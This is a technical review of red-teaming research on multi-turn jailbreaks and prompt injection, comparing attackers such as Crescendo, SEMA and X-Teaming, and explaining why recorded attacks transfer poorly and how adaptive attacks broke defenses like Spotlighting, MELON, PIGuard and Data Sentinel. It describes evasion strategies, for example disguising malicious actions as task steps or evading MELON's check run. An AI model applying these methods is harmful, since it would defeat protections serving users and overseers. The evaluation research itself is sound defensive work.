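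with no replies to the right of the bar. If the target refuses the third message, the fourth goes out as written, even if it assumes that the third got an answer. Crescendo, X-Teaming and PLAGUE can all respond to the refusal, because they choose or revise the next message after reading it. SEMA-Auto, despite its similar name, belongs with these three.

Feng and colleagues gave up this ability for two reasons. First, searching over plans alone is much easier than searching over every combination of plans and replies. Second, when a target steers the conversation towards a safe topic, an attacker that responds to its replies may follow, and the attack ends in a harmless discussion.

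On GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA achieved 79.8% of 159 HarmBench goals with one attempt per goal, while Crescendo achieved 47.8%. Crescendo sees the model's replies during the attack and SEMA does not, so an attacker trained to produce plans that usually work can do better than one that sees the replies. Repeated attempts also make up for much of what SEMA cannot see, raising its success rate to 96.8% with five attempts per goal.

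The comparisons on other targets are less informative. Feng and colleagues generated the rival attacks in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, or GPT-4o for X-Teaming, and then sent the same messages to the other models. Crescendo's 34.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, against 70.6% for SEMA, therefore comes from replayed messages. On GPT-oss-20B, the most resistant target in the study, SEMA's lead almost disappeared even though Crescendo's messages were replayed. SEMA scored 39.0% and Crescendo 35.2% with one judge, and both scored 15.1% with another.

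### Which targets the success rates concern

The reported rates cover different models and count success differently. All of them are shares of goals reached.

| Attacker | Targets | Goals reached | Attempts allowed per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo (Russinovich and colleagues) | GPT-4; Gemini Pro | 98%; 100% | Ten runs |
| X-Teaming (Rahman and colleagues) | GPT-4o; Gemini 2.0 Flash; DeepSeek-V3 | 94.3%; 87.4%; 98.1% | Ten plans |
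| X-Teaming, larger budget | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.9%; 96.2% | Fifty plans |
| *PLAGUE* | OpenAI o3; Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.2%; 46.7% | Two attempts of up to six queries |
| SEMA (Feng and colleagues) | GPT-4.1-mini; Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8%; 70.6% | One plan |

Crescendo's success rates fall to 56.2% on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro when counted per run instead of per goal. PLAGUE's headline figures, 81.4% for o3 and 67.3% for Opus 4.1, are averages of a harm score that gives partial credit. The lower figures in the table come from a yes-or-no judge.

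Studies can set different limits even for the same attack. The original Crescendo allowed ten rounds and ten backtracks, while *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of multi-turn attack conversations, allowed eight rounds and two backtracks. The targets' protections also differ. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which adds a protective instruction to every target, points out that X-Teaming's original tests mostly involved models with little or no such protection. The table therefore can't be used to rank the attackers, because that would require comparing them with equal budgets and the same judge.

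### Stronger models make stronger attackers

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They used four attack methods, including Crescendo, on 50 HarmBench goals, and counted a goal as reached if any of up to 25 steps produced a harmful reply. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its general ability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The rank correlation was above 0.84.

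Success also depended on the target's ability. Let $a$ and $t$ be the exam scores of the attacker and the target, written as fractions. The capability gap is

$$\delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the fitted curve is

$$\text{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\delta + b.$$

The median values across targets were $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. With these values, an attacker that scores 62% on the exam reaches about 31% of goals against a target that also scores 62%. Against a target that scores 82%, the same attacker reaches about 7%. If the attacker improves to 82% as well, its success rate returns to 31%.

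This suggests that a benchmark can also go stale by keeping the same attacker model. Its measured attack success will fall as targets become more capable, even if attackers built on newer models do as well as ever. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. Assuming current attack methods remain representative, they also forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them.

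The curve is only a rough guide for any one target. Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than their exam scores predicted, possibly because of heavier safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them from the median. Attack success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science parts of the exam than on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion matters, though this correlation cannot establish that.

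Exam scores may also underrate a small model trained to attack. SEMA's attacker has only 8 billion parameters. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with 1 billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models.

A capable attacker model may need little supporting software. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four attackers, all reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each attacker got a goal, a list of persuasive techniques and ten turns, with no planner, optimizer or library. The targets were nine widely used models, and three model judges scored each reply from 0 to 5 for harm.

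The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairings produced a top-scoring reply. Rates for individual models vary widely. Among attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got such a reply from at least one target on 90% of requests, and Qwen3 235B did so on 12.9%. Among targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave such a reply to at least one attacker on 90% of requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so on 2.9%.

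The version that Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) later published in *Nature Communications* includes a control with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker. Only 4 of 900 replies got the top score, and Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that reasoning is essential. One model is weak evidence for that conclusion. X-Teaming succeeded with a non-reasoning attacker, though it also had a separate planner and optimizer, which may have served the same function as reasoning. Reasoning is also not enough by itself, since Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, mostly failed.

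The 2026 version also tests a simple defense in which the system appends to every incoming message an instruction to refuse escalating requests. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply. A full test would also need an attacker designed with knowledge of the instruction.

Models can now work on that design step too. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents devised new attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones. The attacks described so far adjust their messages but keep the same algorithm. PGD had the same weakness against the defense in *The Odds are Odd*. An agent that rewrites attack algorithms could in principle find a better objective itself.

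### Where attacker models fail

Safety training can make a model refuse to attack. When Feng and colleagues tried to train Llama 3.2 3B without first overcoming its refusals, it kept refusing to write attacks and learned nothing. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their attackers to stop refusing before measuring anything. Hagendorff and colleagues used theirs as released, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped attacking on ethical grounds once it recognized that a jailbreak had worked. Qwen3 235B often revealed its tactics to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. These failures partly explain its low success rate, so evaluators should read the attacker's messages before concluding that the target is robust.

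Attackers also repeat themselves. In the same study, 84.8% of the attackers' messages used flattery or rapport-building, and the techniques largely matched the list in the instructions. PLAGUE gained nothing from going beyond six turns, because the attacker forgot earlier exchanges, drifted from the goal or made only weak changes to its last attempt. X-Teaming's planner produced much more varied plans than ActorAttack, with an average diversity score of 0.70 against 0.28. Variety matters for testing because a defense can learn to recognize a live attacker's habits, just as it can learn a recorded script.

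The loop also needs a reliable score. Feng and colleagues rewarded their attacker only for avoiding refusals. It learned to ask harmless questions, which the target never refused, and none of its attacks succeeded. Similarly, ActorAttack avoided a refusal from GPT-oss-20B on 91.7% of HarmBench goals, but a model judge rated only 3.2% of the final replies as successful attacks.

Judges also make mistakes inside the loop. Russinovich and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as the judge, sometimes acknowledged that a reply completed the task but refused to label it a success because that would violate its safety rules. They added a second judge to catch these cases. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the model scoring its automated Crescendo runs did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they ran five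 attacks by hand to make sure those attacks met it.

Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge that scores attempts during the attack while keeping the attacker fixed, using PAIR, an attack that refines a single prompt over many tries. Success within 25 tries barely changed, because a separate judge checked every reply afterwards, but a weaker judge was worse at picking the best single try. They tested only two attackers this way, but the result makes sense. Scoring errors matter little when evaluators keep every attempt and check it later, and much more when the scores train the attacker or determine when it stops.

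## Why does a recorded attack lose force against a new target?

When researchers replay a recorded attack on another model, the attacker's messages stay the same even though the target's replies differ, so a message may refer to something the new model never wrote. A recorded attack can also fail because it succeeded by chance the first time, or because the new target lacks the weakness it exploited. All of these lower the score on replay, so researchers need separate experiments to tell them apart.

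### Messages that no longer fit

Suppose a recorded attack beat model $M$, and someone replays its messages $q_1, \dots, q_T$ against a new target $M'$. The new target's reply at turn $t$ is

$$r'_t = M'(q_t \mid q_1, r'_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r'_{t-1}),$$

but the attacker wrote $q_t$ after reading $M$'s replies, $r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}$. The first message fits as well as ever, because no reply came before it. Any later message may be out of place, and the risk grows with the length of the script. If each later message had an independent 80% chance of still fitting, a five-turn script would stay on track to the end only about 41% of the time. Refusals are the obvious way for a script to break, because the next message may assume an answer that never came. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls this kind of test static, because the model's response has no effect on what comes next.

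Russinovich and colleagues sent GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the exact questions from Crescendo attacks that had succeeded on other models, even where a question referred to the original model's output. The replayed questions still worked on most of the 15 tasks, but less well than attacks made for the target. They succeeded at least 90% of the time on the Election task but almost never on the Explicit and Manifesto tasks.

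The quickest live attack on the Election task took only one or two turns on every model, so there were few turns in which a mismatch could arise. The Explicit task took at least four turns on every model where the attack succeeded. But the Manifesto task took only two or three turns on the models where the attack succeeded, so mismatch is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The live attacker had also failed on at least one model in each of the two tasks that failed on replay.

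The most direct measurement of the mismatch between recorded messages and a new model comes from ordinary assistance. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep track of a user's changing requirements. A simulated user reacts to each reply, and the model passes if its final answer respects everything the user has said. Chen and colleagues took scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation, and reran one model with the user messages from the other's conversation. Models that had failed now passed in 45.8% of cases, and models that had passed now failed in 54.2%. When a model received user messages from one of its own earlier conversations, the verdict changed in only 3.6% of cases.

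These figures may overstate the effect. The control shows that verdicts are stable when the user's messages stay the same, but not how often a fresh conversation with the same model would produce a different verdict. Some models probably passed or failed by luck. Still, a replay test can get the average about right while misjudging many individual cases. On 200 matched cases, the overall pass rate was 35.0% with replayed messages and 36.5% with a live user.

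Some benchmarks, including *CoSafe* and *Red Queen*, avoid the mismatch by also supplying the assistant's earlier replies. Every message then follows from the one before, but the new target has to continue from another model's replies. When Chen and colleagues tested this, the verdict moved towards the other model's result even more often, in 62.5% of cases in one direction and 60.4% in the other. A recorded jailbreak contains the replies of a model that complied, so supplying them may push a new target towards complying. Users of an ordinary chat product can't supply the model's replies this way.

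### Recorded attacks were chosen because they worked

Benchmark makers often keep the attacks that succeeded and throw away the rest. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack can succeed once and fail on the next run against the same model. Let $p$ be the probability that a given script works on a single run against its original target. If researchers run each script once and keep the successes, the expected success rate when they rerun the kept scripts is

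$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \mathbb{E}[p] + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}.$$

If researchers keep only the scripts that worked once, and every script has the same 2% chance of working, only 2% of the kept scripts will work on the next run. In a more realistic case, 100 scripts might have an 80% chance and another 900 a 2% chance. Researchers would then keep about 98 scripts, including 18 that had only a 2% chance, and about 66% of the 98 would work on a rerun. The success rate drops from 100% to 66% although neither the model nor the attack has changed.

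In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured this loss for an attack that submits many randomly altered versions of a request until one works. They sent each successful version to the same model 100 more times. At a standard randomness setting, text attacks worked again only 30% of the time on average, image attacks 25% and audio attacks 15%. For text, the figure ranged from 14.9% on Gemini Pro to 46.0% on Claude Sonnet. With randomness at its minimum, most attacks worked either nearly every time or almost never.

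A commercial model can also change while keeping its name. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) reported that one method's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the release of the paper's recorded attacks, probably because of safety patches.

Researchers can reduce the role of luck by keeping attacks that beat several models. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generated multi-turn attacks using four small open models and tested them on ten others. Randomly selected attacks succeeded 46.0% of the time on average, while those selected for beating the most of the four models succeeded 77.5% of the time.

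### Fifteen rounds against three models

*Adaptive Adversaries* includes experiments on luck and transfer. In 11 of its 21 scenarios, the attacker plants instructions in material that the target processes, such as an email or a meeting transcript. Another six involve leaks of private data, and the other four cover unsafe output, software supply chains and hidden instructions. In one scenario, the target decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the paper's rebuttal to its reviewers. The attacker wins if the target accepts a paper whose review scores are too low. A program checks the output in every scenario.

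Jain and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attack all three models, themselves included. They ran five contests for each scenario and attacker-target pair, which made 945 contests, or 315 per target. They then scored the same transcripts as if the contests had ended earlier. The table shows the share of contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
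|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The rise alone does not show that the attackers adapted, because fifteen rounds also give them fifteen chances to succeed by luck. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each request to a model 100 times unchanged, and the attack success rate reached 50%, as scored by a model judge.

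A rough calculation shows how much of the rise luck could explain. Across all 945 contests, attackers won three in the first round, or 0.32%. Fifteen independent tries at that rate would win

$$1 - (1 - 0.0032)^{15} \approx 4.7\%$$

of contests, and the attackers actually won 11.4%. But a rate based on three wins is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.9%, and at the upper end, blind repetition would win about 13%.

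The scenarios were also likely to show such a rise because Jain and colleagues revised the tasks during development, partly so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The growth may therefore be smaller on tasks without this tuning.

A control that gave all attackers the same limit of 15 attempts provides better evidence of adaptation. Attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none. Opus and GPT-5.4 served as both attackers and targets. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance ($p < 0.0001$), and it remains after excluding two disputed wins in which the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

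The control shows that memory helps, but not which part of it. An attacker that sees only its own earlier attempts could avoid repeating them without learning anything about the target. The benefit also depended on the attacker. Opus won 11 of its 18 contests with memory, and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

Recorded attacks also reflect the model that wrote them. Against Gemini, Opus succeeded in nine of the 21 scenarios, and the three attackers together succeeded in twelve. In a scenario about a merchant in a game, Opus lost all five contests against Gemini, while GPT-5.4 won all five. The three attackers together also produced more distinct successful inputs than a single attacker, but this is weaker evidence than the scenario count. No two attackers ever produced exactly the same successful text, so the combined number of distinct inputs equals the number of contests won.

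### Replaying the successful attacks

Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, of which 12 had beaten Opus, 12 had beaten GPT-5.4 and 38 had beaten Gemini. A trial stopped as soon as an input succeeded. The table shows how often the sequences worked in the 558 trials.

| Sequence had beaten | Replayed on Opus | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
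| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

The recorded attacks succeeded 67.2% of the time overall when rerun on the same model, so they failed about a third of the time even without a change of target. On the other two models they succeeded 11.8% of the time, a further drop of about 55 percentage points.

The 11.8% average hides a strong asymmetry between GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, slightly more often than on GPT-5.4 itself, but sequences that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. The 26 successes make up more than half of all successful transfers, and without that pair of models the transfer rate would be about 5%. The average also depends on the mix of recordings, most of which came from Gemini, the easiest target.

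*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, reports a similar asymmetry, with weaker models at greater risk from attacks developed on more advanced ones. In its tests, the most transferable method averaged a success rate of about 43% on other models. A tester may therefore learn very little about a strong model from a benchmark recorded against a weak one.

Recorded attacks probably fail to transfer largely because models have different weaknesses. In a larger follow-up with live attackers, Gemini accepted the conference paper in 26 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. The order reversed in a scenario where the target had to protect an earlier user's password. Opus leaked the password in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3. A recorded attack on Gemini's handling of rebuttals would probably fail on Opus, because even attackers that could adapt to Opus never got it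 to accept the paper.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found that weaknesses also shift between generations of models. One task tested whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. Models released within a year of a static test for this behaviour scored almost perfectly on it, but an attacker trained by interacting with them still made them fail.

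The replay experiment can't measure how much it matters when an attack's messages don't fit the target's replies. Each frozen input went to a fresh session, where there were no earlier replies to contradict. A script sent into a continuing conversation could lose more force than these sequences did, because it would face that mismatch in addition to the same differences between models.

### How the test setup affects the result

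In the main experiment, the target had no memory of failed attempts. In practice, an attacker can arrange this by opening a new chat, but not within a single conversation. Jain and colleagues so tested targets with and without memory on three scenarios, using Opus as the attacker. They also varied whether the attacker's instructions described separate sessions or one continuing conversation.

| Attacker's instructions | Target forgets | Target remembers |
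|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 17 of 54 (31.5%) |
| Continuing conversation | 2 of 54 (3.7%) | 8 of 54 (14.8%) |

With the instructions for separate sessions, almost all of the drop in the attacker's wins when the target remembered came from one scenario, in which the target extracts action items from a meeting transcript. The attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18 in that scenario but stayed at 5 of 18 in the paper-review scenario. Memory may help a target recognize some repeated attacks, but with so few contests it is hard to say which ones.

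The attacker did worse with instructions for a continuing conversation, even when those instructions were accurate. The 14.8% figure therefore reflects the attacker's instructions as well as the target's memory, and a better attacker might do better against a target that remembers.

Small changes to a target can also defeat a whole type of attack. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, the success rate of live attacks fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Attacks based on false authority stopped working in two scenarios, where they had succeeded in 13 and 10 of 45 contests, but the number of successful attacks in the password scenario stayed at 18 of 45. Someone who tested only with recorded false-authority attacks could therefore conclude that the paragraph had solved the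 problem.

In an open competition, participants wrote their own attack and defense software around a single model, gpt-oss-20b. Over 18,422 contests on the same 21 scenarios, attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the most and least resistant defenders, leaving out contests in which the defender's software failed. An attack recorded against one product may therefore not work against another product that uses the same model. Stronger security did not obviously make defenders less useful. The median team answered 99.1% of ordinary requests helpfully when allowed up to three attempts, and teams' security scores had almost no correlation with their usefulness.

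The main experiment has only five contests in each combination of scenario, attacker and target, so an attacker that won none of five could have a true success rate as high as 43%. The targets also had no working tools. They produced text that would approve a payment or unlock a door, and the program checked that text. A broader check for forbidden output raises the number of wins from 108 to 152 and reverses the order of Opus and GPT-5.4. Jain and colleagues reported a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds in their conference abstract and 7.9% to 16.8% in the full paper. Both versions show the rise from almost nothing, but small differences between models should carry little weight.

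### Recorded dialogues that still work

Recorded dialogues do not always lose coherence on a new model. Song and colleagues tested this on *MultiBreak*, whose messages a trained attacker writes before the conversation starts. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate how naturally each complete conversation flowed, and compared the ratings with those for *Red Queen* and for ActorAttack, which writes its messages during the conversation. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

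| Source of the messages | Target GPT-4.1-mini | Target Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiBreak* (scripted) | 0.947 | 0.706 |
| *Red Queen* (scripted from templates) | 0.995 | 0.784 |
| ActorAttack (live) | 0.879 | 0.756 |

With GPT-4.1-mini as the target, both scripted sets were rated more natural than the live attack. With Llama as the target, all three scores were lower and *MultiBreak* scored lowest. Song and colleagues observe that Llama tends to refuse briefly and end the discussion, while GPT-4.1-mini rarely refuses and keeps talking. This fits the idea that scripted turns no longer fit the conversation once the target refuses, although the ratings don't establish it. The rater was also one of the two targets, and it may have favoured conversations that resembled its own.

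However, coherence may matter less than it seems. On Llama, *MultiBreak*'s dialogues were less coherent than *Red Queen*'s, but they succeeded in 68.2% of single attempts, compared with 7.0% for *Red Queen*, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard. A script can apparently succeed despite some awkward transitions if its last request is effective.

*MultiBreak*'s attacks also transferred well. Song and colleagues built a separate set of 880 dialogues against gpt-oss-20b and tested it on that model and on GPT-5. Llama Guard judged 36.5% of attempts successful on gpt-oss-20b and 32.4% on GPT-5, a drop of only four percentage points on a more capable model. These scripts, like those of Feng and colleagues, were planned in advance and not written in response to a particular model's replies, so they should suffer less from a mismatch with a new target's replies.

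Dialogues that include the original model's replies seem to transfer well too. *Jailbreak Distillation* reports that such dialogues did not work notably better on the model they were made on than on other models, though this comparison covered one attack method and four small models. In *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), complete chat histories from Llama 3.1 had success rates of 76% on Mistral v0.2 and 74% on Qwen-2-7B. We would expect this from the *TurnFlow* results if borrowed replies pull a new model towards the original model's behaviour. The high rates therefore do not show that the user's messages would have worked on their own.

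An attack strategy can also transfer to a new model when a particular attack text does not. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successful prompt injections against 13 models, collected in a public competition. It identifies strategies that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on several model families. The researchers also published 95 attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen but transferred to no closed model. Those 95 were selected, so they don't show how often transfer fails. The competition may also make transfer look easier than it is for a fixed recording, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another.

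## How far do fixed attack sets overstate robustness?

Fixed attack sets greatly overstate the robustness of many published defenses. Adaptive attackers have reached over 90% of their goals against defenses that fixed attacks beat only a few percent of the time. The gap depends on the defense, the underlying model and the effort put into the attack. A few recent defenses have kept a low attack success rate under adaptive testing. Nearly all of these measurements come from tests with single prompts or planted instructions, so they are weaker evidence about multi-turn conversations.

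### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

When a new test gives a higher ASR than an old one, the two tests may differ in whether their attacks are single-turn or multi-turn, fixed or adaptive, and generic or designed around one defense.

A replayed dialogue is multi-turn but fixed. Crescendo is multi-turn and adaptive, but generic because it follows the same plan against every defense. Someone who studies how a filter works and then writes one message to evade it is making a defense-specific, single-turn attack.

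An attacker can adapt by reading the target's replies, by knowing how the defense works, or both. If $F$ is a fixed attack set, $A_r$ an attacker that uses only the replies, and $A_k$ the same attacker with knowledge of the defense added, the static-to-adaptive gap splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A_k) - \mathrm{ASR}(F) = \left[\mathrm{ASR}(A_r) - \mathrm{ASR}(F)\right] + \left[\mathrm{ASR}(A_k) - \mathrm{ASR}(A_r)\right].$$

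Few studies measure both parts on the same defense.

### One prompt against a conversation

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test had 6,986 attacks in total, and the attacker could adapt during the conversation. The table shows the share of single-turn and multi-turn attacks that succeeded against seven of the models.

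| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% | +54 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% | +19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% | +9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% | −26 |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% | −35 |

The difference between single-turn and multi-turn ASR exceeded 15 points for eight of the 15 models. For three of those eight, all from Amazon's Nova family, the multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than the single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn ASR of all 15 models, although about a third of the single prompts succeeded against it. A single-turn score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a longer attack, and can either overstate or understate its robustness.

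These differences do not isolate the effect of conversation, because the multi-turn attacker could also respond to the target, while the single prompts were fixed. The two tests also grouped their attacks by different lists of topics, and Cisco's team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates. A published score may also not apply to the same model in another configuration. For example, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its multi-turn ASR.

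### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) provides the most extensive measurement of the gap between static and adaptive attack results. Most of the team work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve defenses, most of which had an ASR near zero in their original evaluations. Three of the defenses rely on instructions in the prompt, three on training against known attacks, four on separate filters, and two on a secret that the attacker is not supposed to know.

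The study used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient attack, adapted from images to text, was the least reliable kind, and the team used it on only one defense.
- An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning made five attempts per session, reading the target's output and a score after each. The team also gave it the method section of the paper that described the defense.
- An evolutionary search kept a pool of earlier attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote some of them, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the search continued for up to 800 queries.
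- Over 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but did not know whether it had a defense.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed and checked the successful attacks by hand. They tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks and reads data containing planted instructions. The fixed attack was a standard template from the benchmark, and the adaptive attack in the table is the evolutionary search. ASR is the share of attack scenarios in which the agent carried out the planted task.

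| Defense | Type | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | About 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | About 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

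The lowest success rates for fixed attacks are best cases for the defenses. Spotlighting's 1% comes from a test on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. When Spotlighting was tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same attack template succeeded in 28% of scenarios. MetaSecAlign's own 2% is the originally reported figure, but Nasr and colleagues measured 5%.

The other four defenses did no better. The trained attacker achieved 98% of HarmBench goals against RPO, a protective instruction. Against two training methods, it achieved 100% of HarmBench goals for Circuit Breakers and succeeded in every case tested for StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret, it made the model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

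### Why each type of defense failed

Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. Nasr and colleagues' search found attacks that presented the malicious action as a necessary part of the task, so emphasizing the task did not help. RPO, another prompt defense, uses wording that its designers optimized against a collection of existing attacks. The same types of attack succeeded with and without these defenses.

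Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on attacks prepared in advance. The trained attacker often got past these defenses by imitating instructions from the system. Image classifiers trained on attacks prepared in advance had the same problem. They became more robust only when training generated new attacks against the current classifier at each step.

Filters read incoming text and block whatever looks like an attack. Three of the four are small language models fine-tuned on known attacks and harmless text. Google has not disclosed how the fourth, Model Armor, works. With access to the filter's verdict and confidence score, the search came to produce text that resembled ordinary office notices. A filter that classifies such text without its context can catch it only by also blocking many legitimate messages.

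Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags an attack if the model fails. The attacker found wording that redefined the task but still passed this check. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one in the second run. If the agent takes the same action both times, the incoming text probably caused it. To evade MELON, an attack therefore has to work in the first run and stay inactive in the second.

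Against MELON, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, ASR rose from 23% with the fixed template to 76% when the search had no information about MELON, and to 95% when it was given the design. By the two-part calculation given earlier, responding to the target accounts for 53 points of the 72-point gap and information about the defense for 19. The search without that information had found attacks that evaded the second run by chance.

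### How much protection remained

A large gap between static and adaptive attack results does not by itself show that a defense is useless. Nasr and colleagues also attacked the same models with no added defense, which gives a baseline. The table shows the results for two of them.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
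| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Even without a defense, Gemini's ASR is 70 points higher against the adaptive attack than against the fixed one, so much of the gap for the defended versions must come from the weakness of the fixed template. PIGuard's 0% ASR against the fixed attack greatly overstated how secure the system was, but the defense lowered ASR by nearly as much against the adaptive attack (29 points) as against the fixed one (30 points). MELON's reduction shrank from 30 points to 11, and Spotlighting had hardly any effect on Gemini in either test.

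PIGuard's protection also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, and a filter that stops an agent from working will stop some attacks as a result.

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed template failed every time, with or without a defense. Only the adaptive test showed that Spotlighting and PIGuard each lowered the ASR by more than 25 points. With 80 scenarios per test, smaller differences, such as 69% against 75%, could easily be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

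### People against automated search

The human participants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search had only one run at each. Three people each attempted all 29 on their own. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

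Success per submission was much lower. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. A defense can therefore make each attempt far less likely to succeed and still be broken when many people attack it. But the participants varied in skill and chose how much effort to give each scenario, so these percentages only roughly measure a defense's effect.

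### Measurements by other teams

Several months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, attacked eight injection defenses on 100 test cases. Three were detectors, three changed the agent's prompt, one paraphrased incoming text, and one trained the model against injections. The agents were two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The attacker had full access to the models and the defenses, and used gradients to find a string that would make the agent obey a malicious instruction placed next to it. The string also had to get past any detector.

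Adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defense. The average attack success rate for directly harmful actions, such as unauthorized payments, rose from 39% to 90% on Vicuna and from 5% to 87% on Llama. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted attacks on Vicuna and 10% of those on Llama.

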